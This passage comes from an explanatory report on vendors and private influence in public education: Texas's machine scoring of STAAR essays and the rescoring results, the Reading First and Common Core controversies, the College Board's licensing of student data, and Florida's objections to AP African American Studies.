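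The agency introduced an automated scoring engine in December 2023. It built the engine from 3,000 responses that had gone through two rounds of human scoring, and the engine learned to predict the score a person would give (The Texas Tribune, 2024). The agency hired about 6,000 temporary scorers in 2023 and expected to need fewer than 2,000 in 2024. If the engine alone scores three-quarters of the answers, the agency saves roughly $1.30 to $1.70 on each of those answers.

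The engine scores every written answer first, and at least a quarter then go to human scorers, including those on which the engine has low confidence or that it flags as unusual. *STAAR Writing ASE Misconceptions & Facts*, a guide from ESC Region 13, one of the state's regional service centres for schools, lists flags for answers that are blank, very short, repetitive, off topic, in another language or mostly copied from the test material, and for answers with ideas that the engine does not recognise.

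The Texas Education Agency's own study of the spring 2024 tests found that every question met the accuracy criteria on a random sample of answers. The engine did badly on the low-confidence answers, which the agency takes as evidence that it correctly identified which answers people should score. That is a reasonable reading, but it doesn't address answers that the engine scores confidently and wrongly. Those reach a person only if they are among the other answers in the quarter that people score, or if somebody asks for a rescore.

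State officials stress that the engine, unlike ChatGPT, does not learn from one response to the next. The agency can therefore study a sample of scores and expect the engine to treat the remaining answers the same way, so the engine is easier to supervise than a chatbot that a provider can update during the school year.

### What the rescoring found

Many pupils scored zero on writing questions in the first machine-scored exams. Officials pointed to causes other than machine scoring, including the large number of pupils retaking the exam. Stephanie Elizalde, the superintendent in Dallas, told NBC DFW that 45 to 50 percent of pupils there were scoring zero, depending on the grade. She began sending tests back for rescoring.

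People do all the rescoring, and a score can rise or stay the same but cannot fall. A request costs $50 if the score does not change. Figures from the agency, which Menchaca (2026), in *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year*, reported, show how quickly other districts followed Dallas:

| Spring tests | Requests statewide | Scores raised statewide | Dallas requests | Share raised in Dallas |
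|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 2,758 | Not reported | More than 4,600 | About 43% |
| 2025 | 21,620 | Nearly 6,200 by late July (28%) | 5,420 | 35% |
| 2026 | 64,489 | More than 13,300 (about 21%) | More than 5,100 | 34% |

The 2024 figures conflict because they show Dallas making more requests than the whole state. Dallas may have counted individual answers, while the state counted requests on reading exams. The earlier Dallas numbers come from the Longview News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025), and those for 2026 from Bot Mutiny's *Texas STAAR Rescoring Requests Nearly Triple as Schools Challenge Computer Grading* (2026), a summary of Menchaca's reporting.

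The rise in a third of challenged scores is limited evidence against the engine, because districts choose the tests most likely to go up. Two human scorers would also disagree about some essays, and the process records only the disagreements that raise a score. The agency's preferred figure is that rescoring changed less than 0.5 percent of all written reading answers in 2026, as San Angelo LIVE!'s *STAAR Rescoring Requests Spike After Schools Question Computer Grading* (2026) reported. That figure understates scoring errors, because nobody requested rescoring of most of those answers.

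Of the scores raised in 2026, the engine had given 58 percent and people 42 percent. Because the engine scores about three-quarters of all written answers, an answer scored by a person was about twice as likely to have its score raised. This does not prove that people score worse, since they get the hardest answers and districts may have challenged more of their scores. But it is hard to reconcile with the idea that the engine is the main problem.

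The districts' best evidence is the third-grade tests of 2025. Dallas submitted about 450 of them for rescoring and 85 percent came back higher, nearly 40 percent of them by four points or more on a ten-point scale. Statewide, scores rose on about 70 percent of the third-grade tests that districts submitted. Ordinary disagreement between scorers seems unlikely to produce gaps that large, and the agency's general point that scoring varies does not explain why one grade stood out.

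The agency made that point to Michelle Rinehart, the superintendent in Alpine, a West Texas district where scores were raised on 37 percent of the 79 tests it submitted. An official wrote to her that the discrepancies were "not a function of automated scoring itself" and reflected the inherent variability in judging writing. Rinehart accepted this but replied that the state treats the scores as exact when it rates schools. Her objection is strong, because the less consistent the scoring is, the less a single point should count toward a school's grade.

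A few points can decide whether a pupil passes. At Thomas Jefferson High School in Dallas, 22 of the 59 tests that the district submitted for rescoring received higher scores, which moved seven pupils from failing English to passing. Some of them no longer had to take a remedial class. The principal doubted that parents at his school, most of whom have low incomes, would risk $50 on an appeal. The district took that risk for them in 2025, spending about $176,000 if it paid the fee for every unchanged test.

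Five other districts sued Morath in August 2024 to stop him from publishing school ratings, partly because the engine had scored the tests, and 28 more joined them. A trial court blocked the ratings, but the Fifteenth Court of Appeals reversed that decision in July 2025. Texas officials are immune from such suits unless they exceed their legal authority. The districts' administrators described surprising results but called no expert on testing, while members of the state's own advisory committee defended the engine at length. One of them, Andrew Ho of Harvard, testified that automated scoring did better than a second human scorer would.

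The court also accepted the committee as the independent judge of the tests that state law requires. The commissioner appoints its members, but the districts had no evidence that he controlled their conclusions. Chief Justice Scott Brister added that rescoring can show that a person and the engine disagreed but not necessarily which was right. He is right, but the agency lets the person's score replace the engine's whenever it is higher. The ruling settled the limits of Morath's authority, but it is much weaker evidence of whether the engine scored accurately.

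The largest correction of 2026 came in September, when the agency gave extra credit to about 27,200 pupils after experts reviewed answers of a word or a short phrase. That was roughly twice as many pupils as the rescoring requests had helped. Texas Public Radio's *After rescoring STAAR exams, 11 Texas districts seeing A-F grades improve* (2026) gives an agency spokesman's example, a pupil who typed "ferst" for "first". The engine had scored none of these answers, and the agency found the problem in its own annual review without waiting for districts to complain.

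### A new test from 2027

In September 2025 Governor Greg Abbott signed House Bill 8, which replaces STAAR with three shorter tests a year from 2027–28, according to The Texas Tribune's *Texas is officially replacing STAAR* (2025). Pupils will take STAAR for the last time in spring 2027.

The new law promises results within 48 hours, according to CBS News, which leaves little time for people to read essays and will probably increase the state's reliance on machines. But it also requires the Texas Education Agency to automatically rescore certain reading tests by hand. The agency began early, in December 2025, with essays by pupils one point short of the next performance level, according to its *Automatic ECR Rescoring for Students One Point from the Next Performance Level*. These pupils now get a second reading without their district having to pay for it.

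House Bill 8 also requires the state to publish ratings every year and restricts lawsuits over them, so districts will find it harder to repeat the 2024 case. In return, they may be able to stop using the state's vendors for some tests. In May 2026, the Texas Education Agency invited proposals for alternatives to its beginning- and middle-of-year tests, but not its end-of-year test (*Request for Alternative BOY & MOY Assessments*, 2026).

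## Reading First and the Common Core: private interests in public curriculum decisions

England and Texas struggled to control vendors they had already hired. Private interests can also shape a public decision earlier, while officials are still deciding what schools may buy or should teach. This happened in Reading First, a federal programme that began paying for reading lessons in 2002. Critics say it happened again with the Common Core, a set of school standards that most states adopted from 2010.

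### A grant programme that could not name products

Congress created Reading First in the No Child Left Behind Act of 2001, which became law in January 2002. The programme gave states about $1 billion a year to improve the teaching of reading from kindergarten to third grade. Each state's share depended on how many poor children lived there, but the state had to submit an acceptable plan before it received any money. It then awarded grants to school districts, which spent them on textbooks, tests and training.

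Schools had to use programmes based on rigorous research that independent experts had reviewed. But Congress had forbidden the Education Department to endorse any curriculum, so officials had to reject unscientific programmes without telling states which to use instead.

Congress made this harder by loosening the test. The Bush administration first wanted to pay only for programmes that studies had directly shown to work, according to *Too Good to Last* (Stern, 2008), a defence of Reading First from the Fordham Institute, a think tank that favours phonics. Only Direct Instruction and Success for All would have qualified. After pressure from textbook publishers and others, Congress also admitted programmes merely based on research, which is much easier to claim.

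Under the law, a panel of outside experts was supposed to judge each state's plan. The Education Department, the National Institute for Literacy, the National Research Council and a federal institute for child health were each to choose at least three members. The Education Department drew up 25 criteria, and the experts rated each plan against them.

### What the Inspector General found

The makers of three reading programmes, including Success for All, complained to the U.S. Department of Education's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reading First*. The inspectors wrote six reports. The first, *The Reading First Program's Grant Application Process* (2006), dealt with how states won their grants.

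The department had split the experts into 16 subpanels of five. No subpanel included someone from each of the four bodies, and seven had only the department's nominees. Officials had agreed to set up a 12-member panel to oversee the subpanels, but they never did, and nobody could tell the inspectors why.

Christopher Doherty, the programme's director, also controlled what states heard from the experts. Each subpanel's chair summarised what a state needed to fix, but Doherty and his assistant replaced the summary with their own report, changing some comments, dropping others and adding new ones. One summary of Wisconsin's plan ran to 88 pages, but the state received a four-page version. Doherty had advised his superior against letting the chairs join his calls with states, because the department would "lose a bit of control". Nevada applied five times, and the woman who wrote its plan told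 the inspectors she had felt she was guessing what the reviewers wanted.

The inspectors checked 12 application files. In five of them, the department had awarded the grant although the subpanel's last recorded verdict was disapproval. The department replied that the panels were only advisory and that the remaining problems were minor, but the inspectors did not accept that they were minor.

Doherty had previously run a project in Baltimore's schools that used Direct Instruction, a heavily scripted teaching method that requires a McGraw-Hill product, *Reading Mastery*. He nominated three reviewers with professional ties to the method, who together helped review 23 states' plans. The department asked reviewers about financial interests, but it left out a question about impartiality that its ethics lawyer had suggested, and it did not check their résumés. The inspectors read 25 of the résumés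 and found significant ties to Direct Instruction in six.

Doherty also intervened over particular products after the department had approved states' plans:

| State | Product | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Maryland | *Reading Mastery* | Doherty feared that the state would class it as a mere supplement. Advisers from his circle helped the state choose, and it became one of seven approved core programmes |
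| Maine | Rigby Literacy | The state reversed its decision to approve it |
| New Jersey | Rigby Literacy, Wright Group Literacy | The state stopped its districts from using them |
| Massachusetts | Four programmes in four districts | Three districts switched. The fourth kept Wright Group and lost its funding |
| North Dakota | Rigby Literacy | Three schools kept it and lost their funding |
| Kentucky | Rigby Literacy, Reading Recovery | The state defended both in writing and heard nothing more. The districts kept them |

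Kentucky officials had asked Doherty to put his objections in writing, and he refused. One state is weak evidence, but this suggests that some of his power depended on nobody asking for a formal decision. He seems to have understood this, since he told a colleague that "program-bashing is best done off or under the major radar screens".

Most states did not report this kind of pressure. In a survey by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, ten states said they had received suggestions to drop particular programmes or tests, and four said they had received suggestions to adopt particular ones. Forty-eight said the department's staff had been helpful in implementing Reading First.

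### Advisers with products to sell

The department had more influence over tests than over textbooks. The National Institute for Literacy had paid researchers at the University of Oregon to review reading tests. They examined 29 of the hundreds available and judged 24 acceptable. Members of the review committee had direct ties to seven of those 24. Doherty told the committee's leader, Edward Kame'enui, to post the review on the university's website before the institute had received the final copy. Doherty had not consulted the institute, which later decided not to publish the review itself because doing so might look like an endorsement.

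One of the tests was DIBELS, a set of short reading checks designed by Roland Good, a committee member. The Inspector General told Congress that 43 states said they would use it (Higgins, 2007, *Mismanagement and Conflicts of Interest in the Reading First Program*). DIBELS was free to download, which probably explains some of its popularity. But when the Center on Education Policy, a research group, compared the first and final plans of ten states, it found that four had added DIBELS after the first review and none had dropped it. Kentucky's associate education commissioner testified that reviewers had repeatedly advised the state to switch to DIBELS, and that one consultant on the state's application had financial ties to the test (Manzo, 2007, *'Reading First' Information Sent to Justice Dept*).

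Money was a clearer problem among the people the department paid to advise states. It hired RMC Research for $37 million to run regional advice centres, and RMC did not properly screen its consultants for conflicts of interest. In May 2007 Edward Kennedy, the Democratic chairman of the Senate education committee, published an investigation into four of the centres' directors. *Senate Report Details 'Reading First' Conflicts of Interest* (Manzo, 2007) reports that all four had substantial financial ties to publishers while they were advising states on how to win grants.

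The case against Kame'enui was the strongest. He ran the western centre while Scott Foresman, a Pearson company, was paying him as co-author of one of its reading programmes. After the publisher met a senior department official in 2002, while the department was still reviewing states' plans, Kame'enui wrote that Pearson was well placed to "exact influence" with the official. A few weeks before Kennedy's report, he told a House committee that he and his colleagues had no real conflicts of interest.

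The evidence against the others was weaker. Sharon Vaughn said her university had vetted her outside work and that the work had never influenced her advice. Douglas Carnine said he received no royalties from reading programmes for the grades that Reading First covered. These claims may be true, but a state asking a centre which programme would satisfy the department had no way to check them.

### Resignation, cuts and the defenders' case

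The Los Angeles Times' *'Reading First' Fails Audit* reported that Doherty resigned as the first report came out in September 2006, and that Education Secretary Margaret Spellings promised to adopt all its recommendations. In 2007 the department set up an advisory committee with members from all four bodies, as the law had required from the start. John Higgins, the Inspector General, told Congress that he had referred some of his findings to the Justice Department. Congress cut the programme's budget from $1 billion to $393 million for 2008 and gave it nothing for 2009.

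The programme's defenders, led by the Fordham Institute's Chester Finn and Michael Petrilli, call the scandal almost entirely fiction. They mainly argue that Congress had asked officials to keep out unproven programmes, and that Doherty did so. The inspectors accused him of favouring a teaching method, not of profiting from it. Few Reading First schools adopted Direct Instruction. They also point out that almost every qualified reading expert has some connection to one of the few programmes that work, so a panel without such ties might have had little expertise.

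Petrilli had worked in the department and was a friend of Doherty's. The chair who reviewed Wisconsin's plan attached an 11-page attack on Reading Recovery because the state intended to use it. This does not fit the defenders' claim that the panels never saw the names of the programmes that states planned to use.

Their main argument still holds. Higgins told Congress that he could not say for certain that the department had broken the ban on controlling curriculum, because his office had not examined whether the blocked programmes had a scientific basis. If they had none, Doherty was enforcing the law. But the department never documented its reasons for rejecting them, so the publishers and states had no decision to challenge. If Doherty was right about the science, he could easily have explained his reasons in writing.

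### Did Reading First teach children to read?

Congress had also ordered an independent evaluation. Researchers planned to assign schools to the programme at random, but most states had started handing out grants before the study began, as Education Week (2008) reported. The researchers instead used a *regression discontinuity* design, which relied on districts that had ranked their eligible schools by a score, such as poverty or past reading results, and funded only those on one side of a cut-off. In a district that funded every school with a poverty score of 60 or more, for example, schools that scored 59 and 61 would serve very similar children, so once researchers allow for the score, any remaining gap in results probably comes from the grant.

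The Institute of Education Sciences' *Reading First Impact Study Final Report* (2008) covers a sample of 248 schools, 125 of them with grants, in 17 districts and one statewide programme. One district assigned its ten schools at random. Pupils in the first three grades took a standard comprehension test, and observers recorded reading lessons in the first and second grades. The grants averaged about $600 per pupil.

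Teachers in the funded schools reported spending about 106 minutes a day on reading, against the 87 the researchers would have expected without the programme. But Gamse, Jacob and colleagues (2008), in *Reading First Impact Study Final Report*, found no statistically significant effect on comprehension in any of the three grades. First graders did get better at decoding, turning letters into words. The U.S. Department of Education's *Reading First Impacts Instruction of Struggling Readers* (2008) put the gain at three months of schooling and claimed progress in decoding, phonics and fluency. That claim was generous, since the researchers had measured the gain with a single test in a single spring.

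Supporters objected that the comparison schools had picked up the same methods, which would hide the programme's benefits. More than half of Reading First districts told the Center on Education Policy that they used parts of the programme in other schools, so spillover probably shrank the measured effect. It cannot be the whole explanation, though, because the observers still found clear differences in teaching between the two groups of schools.

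The study compared schools with and without grants, not one textbook with another, so it cannot show whether Doherty backed the right products. RMC Research, which had helped to run the programme, was also one of the evaluation's contractors. A bill by Howard McKeon, the senior Republican on the House education committee, would have banned that overlap. The result was unfavourable, however, so RMC's involvement is unlikely to have biased the findings in the programme's favour.

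### Who wrote and paid for the Common Core

The Common Core State Standards list what pupils should know in English and mathematics in each grade. They do not prescribe lessons or textbooks, but publishers and test-makers build their products around them. According to Stateline's *Common Questions About the Common Core* (2013), the National Governors Association and the Council of Chief State School Officers, which represents the states' top education officials, created the standards with Achieve, a Washington non-profit. Both associations are private bodies with public officials as members, so open-records laws generally did not apply to their work.

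Teams of academics, state officials and policy groups wrote the drafts behind closed doors and circulated them confidentially, Education Week (2010) reported. States commented on drafts in early 2010, the public could comment from 10 March to 2 April, and the final version came out in June. The two associations received more than 10,000 comments but declined to publish them and released 15 pages of summaries instead, according to Education Week (2010). Outsiders therefore could not check how much the comments had influenced the final version.

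Much of the money for the Common Core came from the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation. *The Washington Post's 'Tense' Talk With Bill Gates on Common Core* (Walsh, 2014), drawing on the *Post*'s investigation, recounts that in 2008 Gene Wilhoit, who then led the school chiefs' council, and David Coleman, an early advocate of the standards, asked Bill Gates to pay for the project. Gates agreed some weeks later. The foundation gave more than $200 million, according to the Philanthropy Roundtable's *Common Core State Standards*, and scores of other philanthropies contributed. The Gates Foundation later helped pay for inBloom, a system for storing pupils' records that was intended partly to match pupils with lessons built on the standards.

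The federal government rewarded states for adopting the standards, though it did not write them. In 2009 it announced Race to the Top, a competition for about $4 billion in education grants. Work on common standards was worth 40 of the 500 points, and in the second round states had until 2 August 2010 to adopt them, two months after the final version appeared. The Education Department later made "college- and career-ready" standards a condition for waiving parts of the No Child Left Behind Act. States could meet that condition with their own standards, so the government pressured them to adopt the common standards but did not require it.

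### Private capture or voluntary adoption?

The historian Diane Ravitch called the episode the closest thing to "an educational coup" in American history. In *The Inside Story of How Bill Gates Bought the Common Core Standards* (2014), she argues that one donor changed schooling in almost every state with very little debate, and that nearly every important education group was taking the foundation's money to study or promote the standards. If she is right about the funding, states had few independent experts to consult.

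Supporters replied that the states had led the work and adopted the standards freely. Achieve (2010) described a process led by governors and school chiefs in 48 states, but Achieve was one of the organisations behind the standards and so was not neutral. States could also refuse the standards or withdraw later. By June 2014 Indiana, South Carolina and Oklahoma had decided to leave, reducing the number of participating states from 45 to 42, according to WGBH's *Tough Week for the Common Core* (2014). Each departing state faced tens of millions of dollars in costs for new standards, materials and teacher retraining.

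"Capture" is probably the wrong word for the Gates Foundation's role, since the foundation was not selling textbooks or tests to the states. But the complaint about accountability does not depend on a profit motive. Voters could remove a governor who adopted the standards but not the donor who had paid for them, and in many states they first heard of the standards after their officials had agreed to them.

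### The Pearson Foundation's courses

Pearson stood to profit from the new standards. Its charity, the Pearson Foundation, had begun developing Common Core courses by 2010 and announced in April 2011 that it would create 24 online courses with the Gates Foundation. New York's attorney general, Eric Schneiderman, concluded that Pearson's executives expected to make tens of millions of dollars in profit by selling the courses. They also believed that the link with a "prominent foundation" would raise Pearson's standing with policymakers, according to *New York Times* passages quoted in Ravitch (2013), *Breaking News Pearson Foundation Fined Millions for Violating Laws*. Until 2012 every member of the charity's board was a Pearson executive, according to an opinion article in HuffPost.

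After Schneiderman began investigating, the foundation sold the unfinished courses to Pearson for $15.1 million. In December 2013 it agreed to pay $7.7 million to settle the case (Gewertz, *Pearson Foundation Agrees to Settlement in Dispute Over Curriculum Development Funds*, 2013). Most of the money went to 100Kin10, a project to train science and mathematics teachers. The foundation had also paid for state education officials to attend conferences where Pearson appeared and its competitors did not. It promised to keep Pearson's executives and products out of its future meetings (EdSurge, *Pearson Foundation Agrees to $7.7M Settlement*, 2013).

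Pearson and the foundation denied breaking any law but conceded that their relationship "could have been clearer and more transparent", according to EdWeek Market Brief's *Pearson Charitable Foundation to Close Its Doors*. No court ruled on the allegations, and EdSurge noted that there was no conclusive evidence that the trips had won Pearson any contracts. The foundation closed at the end of 2014.

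### Two test consortia that states ran together

States also needed tests that matched the standards, and many decided to develop them jointly. In September 2010 the Education Department awarded about $330 million to two groups of states, the Partnership for Assessment of Readiness for College and Careers (PARCC) and the Smarter Balanced Assessment Consortium. PARCC started with roughly 25 members and Smarter Balanced with roughly 30, and some states belonged to both. Vendors did much of the work under contract, while full member states voted on the design of the tests.

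Those votes gave states power over a product in use. In November 2014, Smarter Balanced's members voted on the scores that would count as proficient. In May 2015, after PARCC's first full season, its governing board voted to cut about 90 minutes from the tests and to replace two testing periods with one. Neither QCA in England nor the Texas Education Agency had shared such decisions with other public customers. PARCC's arrangement comes closer to co-governance than theirs, although Pearson, which delivered the tests, had influence only through its contract and advice.

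Joint ownership did not remove doubts about how the states chose their vendors. New Mexico ran the PARCC tender for the other states in 2014, and Pearson was the only bidder. A competitor, the American Institutes for Research, complained that the terms favoured Pearson.

PARCC's membership fell as the Common Core became a political liability. Florida, which had managed the consortium's federal grant, began to pull out in 2013, and only 11 states and the District of Columbia gave the PARCC tests in spring 2015. Each departure left fewer states to share the cost of writing questions. In 2017 a new non-profit, New Meridian, took over management of PARCC's questions and began licensing them to individual states, and the state-run consortium no longer exists.

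Smarter Balanced still operates, with about a dozen fee-paying members, and is based at the University of California. California's membership probably helps, because the state tests around three million pupils a year and can cover much of the fixed cost.

### Influence before the contract

A district that bought *Reading Mastery* or a Common Core textbook could run a fair tender, but only after others had narrowed its choices. In the first case, advisers had told its state which programmes were likely to win approval. In the second, a privately funded group had written the standards that every bidder had to meet. The district could bargain over price and training, but it had no say in those earlier decisions. Contract terms like those QCA negotiated with ETS would not have helped, because they bind a vendor only after the customer has chosen it.

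After Reading First, Congress mostly considered remedies that dealt with advisers. Kennedy's report called for them to disclose their financial ties, and McKeon's bill would have required contractors to screen their staff. Neither would have covered a foundation that pays for standards, or a company that pays for officials to attend its conferences. Similarly, AI companies that fund teacher training can influence what teachers expect from a chatbot before a district has written its requirements.

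## The College Board: student data sales and Florida's objections to a course

The College Board is a private American non-profit that sells tests and courses to public schools and charges colleges for information about pupils. It runs the SAT, a college admissions test unrelated to England's Sats, and the PSAT, a version for younger pupils. Its Advanced Placement (AP) courses let high-school pupils earn college credit by passing an exam. According to Newsday, it has more than 6,000 member colleges, school districts, high schools and scholarship bodies, so some of its customers are also its members. Its chief executive, David Coleman, had earlier helped persuade Bill Gates to pay for the Common Core.

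Taxpayers cover much of the cost of the tests. New Hampshire made the SAT its statewide high-school test in 2016, and the New Hampshire Department of Education (2018) later asked for a contract without competitive bidding because nobody else sells the SAT. It budgeted $852,500 for the 2019 financial year, half of it federal money. The New Hampshire Department of Education (2023) wanted to keep the test partly so it could keep comparing results. Each added year of results makes switching harder, which is a mild form of lock-in.

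### How exam-day answers reached colleges

Until 2022, New York schools helped the College Board collect pupils' data for colleges, though the schools did not sell it themselves. A school or the state contracted with the College Board to give an exam during the school day. During the exam session, or when they opened an online account, pupils saw optional questions about their grades, intended subject, religious activities and parents' income. They could also agree to join the Student Search Service, known as Search. The College Board then licensed the details of those who joined to colleges and scholarship programmes, which used them to recruit students. A college could request the details of pupils whose scores fell within a certain range.

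The College Board told state officials that about 80 percent of pupils agreed to take part in Search. The law firm Goodwin's *College Board Settles for $750,000 Penalty for Sharing and Selling Student Data* (2024) points out that pupils were unlikely to refuse, because the request came in the middle of an important exam and held out the prospect of scholarships. Withdrawing was harder than joining because pupils needed an online account to leave, and some who had joined did not have one, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *Time to Hit the Books for Student Privacy Compliance* (2024).

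Caldera (2019) reported that Search drew on up to 2.5 million names and served 1,900 colleges and other organisations. The College Board has not disclosed its income from the service. The Parent Coalition for Student Privacy, a campaign group, estimates in *Victory at last!* that it is more than $100 million a year nationally. The coalition says names once cost about 50 cents each. At that price, $100 million would mean licensing each of the 2.5 million names about 80 times, which is plausible with 1,900 buyers. The College Board later moved to subscriptions, which the coalition says can cost a buyer half a million dollars a year or more.

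The College Board forbids buyers to pass student data on, except to contractors such as mailing firms. According to the coalition, *The New York Times* found in 2018 that one buyer had resold names to a company that marketed expensive programmes to families. One of these, a "Congress of Future Science and Technology Leaders", cost $985 to attend. A school that had contracted for a test could not have known that its pupils' names would reach that company.

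### New York enforces its law

New York's Education Law 2-d, passed in 2014, forbids vendors from selling pupils' data or using it for marketing, even if a parent consents. It is stricter than the federal law, FERPA, under which a parent's consent is usually enough. But the state took years to write the regulations, and the College Board lobbied for an exemption. In July 2019 the education department published a draft that would have allowed the practice with consent.

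That September, Betty Rosa, then head of the state's education board, called both sides to a meeting. There, the coalition's co-chair offered to accept data sharing if the College Board named the recipients, obtained parents' informed consent and charged nothing. The College Board refused. This account comes from an opponent, but the department did drop the exemption a few weeks later.

The licensing continued because nobody enforced the law. Parents could not sue under it, and New York City kept signing contracts with the College Board that did not expressly prohibit data sales. In 2022, the College Board stopped inviting pupils to join Search during school-day tests at the request of the state education department, which could have asked as early as 2014.

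New York Attorney General Letitia James and the state education department announced a settlement with the College Board on 13 February 2024. They said that the College Board had improperly licensed the data of more than 237,000 New York pupils in 2019 alone, had supplied New York data to more than 1,000 institutions between 2018 and 2022, and had used pupils' data for its own marketing. The College Board agreed to pay $750,000 and to stop using data from its school contracts for commercial or marketing purposes. It may still send pupils' data, with consent, to the colleges they apply to, and use the data to check whether its tests are valid.

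The payment was about $3 for each pupil in the 2019 count, with nothing for the other years. The coalition notes that the law allowed up to $10 a pupil, or roughly $2.4 million for 2019 alone. The payment was probably too small to deter a vendor with this much income, so the ban on future use matters more.

The College Board (2024) disputed the state's reading of the law, arguing that legislators had aimed it at new technology companies and not at standardised testing. It stressed that the state had not found that Search harmed students or that colleges misused the data. It also said that students who connect with colleges through Search get 29 percent more offers of admission. Students who respond to colleges are presumably more eager to attend one, so the figure probably overstates Search's effect.

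The College Board had made an even weaker claim earlier, during the lobbying. It cited a study in which licensing a pupil's name raised the pupil's chance of enrolling at the college that licensed it by 22 percent. The coalition found in a footnote that the rise was from about 0.1 percent to 0.12 percent, or two extra students for every 10,000 names. Small gains could add up for a pupil whose name goes to dozens of colleges, though some of those gains would only move students from one college to another.

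New York was the first state to fine the College Board over data sharing, according to Bloomberg Law's *College Board Fined Over Licensing New York State Students’ Data* (2024). By the coalition's count, at least twenty other states had similar bans in 2019, including California and Illinois. In May 2023, the Federal Trade Commission accused another vendor, the online learning platform Edmodo, of using children's data for advertising and leaving schools to handle its legal duties on consent.

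### What the College Board does with the data now

Pupils who take the SAT or PSAT at school now get a different service, Connections. The College Board passes colleges' messages to pupils without giving the colleges any personal information, and pupils decide whether to reply. A school, district or state can also refuse Connections altogether, according to the College Board's *Connections* policy, and the College Board does not offer it in New York. Public customers did not have this option to refuse before. The enrolment consultancy Ruffalo Noel Levitz, in *What Enrollment Managers Need to Know About College Board Connections*, attributes the change mainly to privacy laws.

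School-day testing also includes fewer personal questions. Ten optional questions cover topics such as race, grades and parents' education, and under the College Board's *Digital SAT Suite Student Data Privacy* policy, schools may tell pupils not to answer them. The questions no longer cover income or religion.

Search continues for pupils who take the SAT at a weekend or sign up online. Outside New York it also recruits AP exam takers, according to the parents' guide to the College Board's *Student Search Service*. AP classes are part of school, so families still can't easily tell school data from private data. The same guide says that Search never shares test scores, while the privacy policy for the College Board's *Student Search Service* lists score ranges among the information it shares. Both statements can be true, but a parent who read only the first would probably be misled.

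In late November 2026 intruders also reached the College Board's systems for creating accounts and applying for financial aid. The College Board (2026) said that they had obtained basic account information for some users and, according to its preliminary assessment, had used sophisticated AI tools. By 2 December it had found no evidence that they had reached its store of test scores. Merod (2026) reported in *Cybersecurity incidents expose College Board, Turnitin user data* that Turnitin, which checks students' work for plagiarism, disclosed an intrusion in the same week, and that it was unclear whether the two were related. Purpose limitation does not prevent theft, so the amount of data a vendor keeps matters too. In 2024 the coalition complained that New York City's privacy terms for the SAT set no date for deleting pupils' records.

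### A course that Florida rejected

New York made the College Board change how it treated New York pupils, while Florida's dispute with it was about the content of a national course, AP African American Studies. The College Board began piloting the course in 60 schools in autumn 2022, shortly after Florida passed House Bill 7, one of its laws restricting how schools may teach about race.

In February 2023, the Florida Department of Education (2023) published a dated log of its contacts with the College Board, which replied with its own account the next day (College Board, 2023). A *framework* is the official outline of an AP course and tells teachers what the exam will cover.

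| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 29 April 2022 | The College Board finished the materials for the pilot |
| 1 July 2022 | Florida officials wrote that the course might include content that state law did not permit |
| 23 September 2022 | Florida said it could not list the course without revisions |
| 16 November 2022 | The two sides discussed the course, and the College Board said that it would be revised |
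| 12 January 2023 | Florida rejected the course |
| 1 February 2023 | The College Board published a revised framework |
| 7 February 2023 | Florida listed 19 topics that it said the revision had removed |
| 24 April 2023 | The College Board announced a further revision |
| 6 December 2023 | It published the new framework, for use from autumn 2024 |

In its rejection letter, Florida called the course "inexplicably contrary to Florida law" and said it lacked educational value, WFTV reported. The February framework no longer required students to study Black Lives Matter and reparations, though they could choose them for a research project. In a later letter, Florida said it was "by no coincidence" that so many topics had been removed.

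### Did the College Board give way?

The College Board's main argument is about timing. It says that surveys of college courses had shown by spring 2022 that the pilot had about 20 percent too many topics, and that it chose the cuts by comparing the pilot with college syllabuses. It also says that no Florida official saw the new framework before publication. Education Week (2023) reported that the College Board had told its members the same on 26 January, before the framework came out.

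The College Board also says Florida never gave it anything to act on. It asked three times for specific objections, and the only written ones it received were in a tweet by the education commissioner, Manny Diaz. Four of the six items he criticised were not in the pilot framework. Florida's log partly supports this complaint. It cites statutes and "areas of concern", but the only two terms it names from the discussions are "systemic marginalization" and "intersectionality", the idea that race, sex and other characteristics combine to shape a person's experience. Florida claims credit for the removal of 19 topics but does not show that it asked for most of those removals.

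But the log does record an awkward exchange in November 2022. By Florida's account, the College Board called those two terms integral to the course and said it could not remove them. By February they were gone from the framework. The timing of the release also looked suspicious. The College Board had planned to post the updated framework in spring 2024, but it announced an earlier date twelve days after Florida's rejection letter (K-12 Dive, 2023). But an early release does not prove that anyone rewrote the content in January, and a framework for a whole course would be hard to rewrite in under three weeks.

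The best evidence is the College Board's longer defence, *Our commitment to AP African American Studies, the scholars, and the field* (2023). In it, the College Board denied any negotiation with Florida and called the state's phone calls "absent of substance". Yet it said Florida had asked what "intersectionality" meant, so it knew the word was a problem there. It also said it had looked hard at such terms because people used them as "political weapons", and that the new approach let teachers cover the essentials "without putting their livelihoods at risk". Those risks came from state laws like Florida's. Even if the College Board decided on every cut itself, it may have written the course with restrictive states in mind.

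The next revision makes that reading more likely. Scholars protested, and in April the College Board agreed to change the course again. The December version made intersectionality and the origins of the Nation of Islam required content. In *The Revised AP African American Studies* (Najarro, 2023), Brandi Waters, who managed the course, agreed with critics that the February version made "far too much essential content" optional. If she is right, the February version did not simply keep what mattered most for college credit. Waters also said that no state had requested or influenced any version, which is hard to reconcile with the remark about teachers' livelihoods.

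### One customer and a shared product

Florida examined the product before accepting it, told the vendor about its concerns and refused to approve it, steps that QCA and the Texas Education Agency had sometimes failed to take. If the course had stayed the same, the refusal would have affected only Florida's pupils. But the College Board keeps one framework for all schools because colleges everywhere give credit for the same AP exam. In the pilot's second year, about 13,000 pupils in nearly 700 schools across 40 states studied from a framework that one state's objections may have shaped.

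Florida's defenders can fairly call this democratic control, since the state's voters elected the legislators who passed the law, while the College Board is unelected. That is a good argument for letting Florida decide what its own public schools teach, but it gives Florida no authority over pupils in other states, whose voters had no part in the decision. The National Council for Black Studies called the rejection politically motivated. Several days before the revised course came out, Concerned Communities for America praised the College Board for agreeing to change it in response to Florida.

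The scholars who got the course changed back were not elected either, and their revision also applied to every state, but they made their case in public. Florida's officials put few of their objections to the course in writing. Christopher Doherty had likewise avoided putting his objections in writing when he steered states away from reading programmes. Without written reasons from Florida, other customers could not judge whether the state had found a real error or just disliked the subject.

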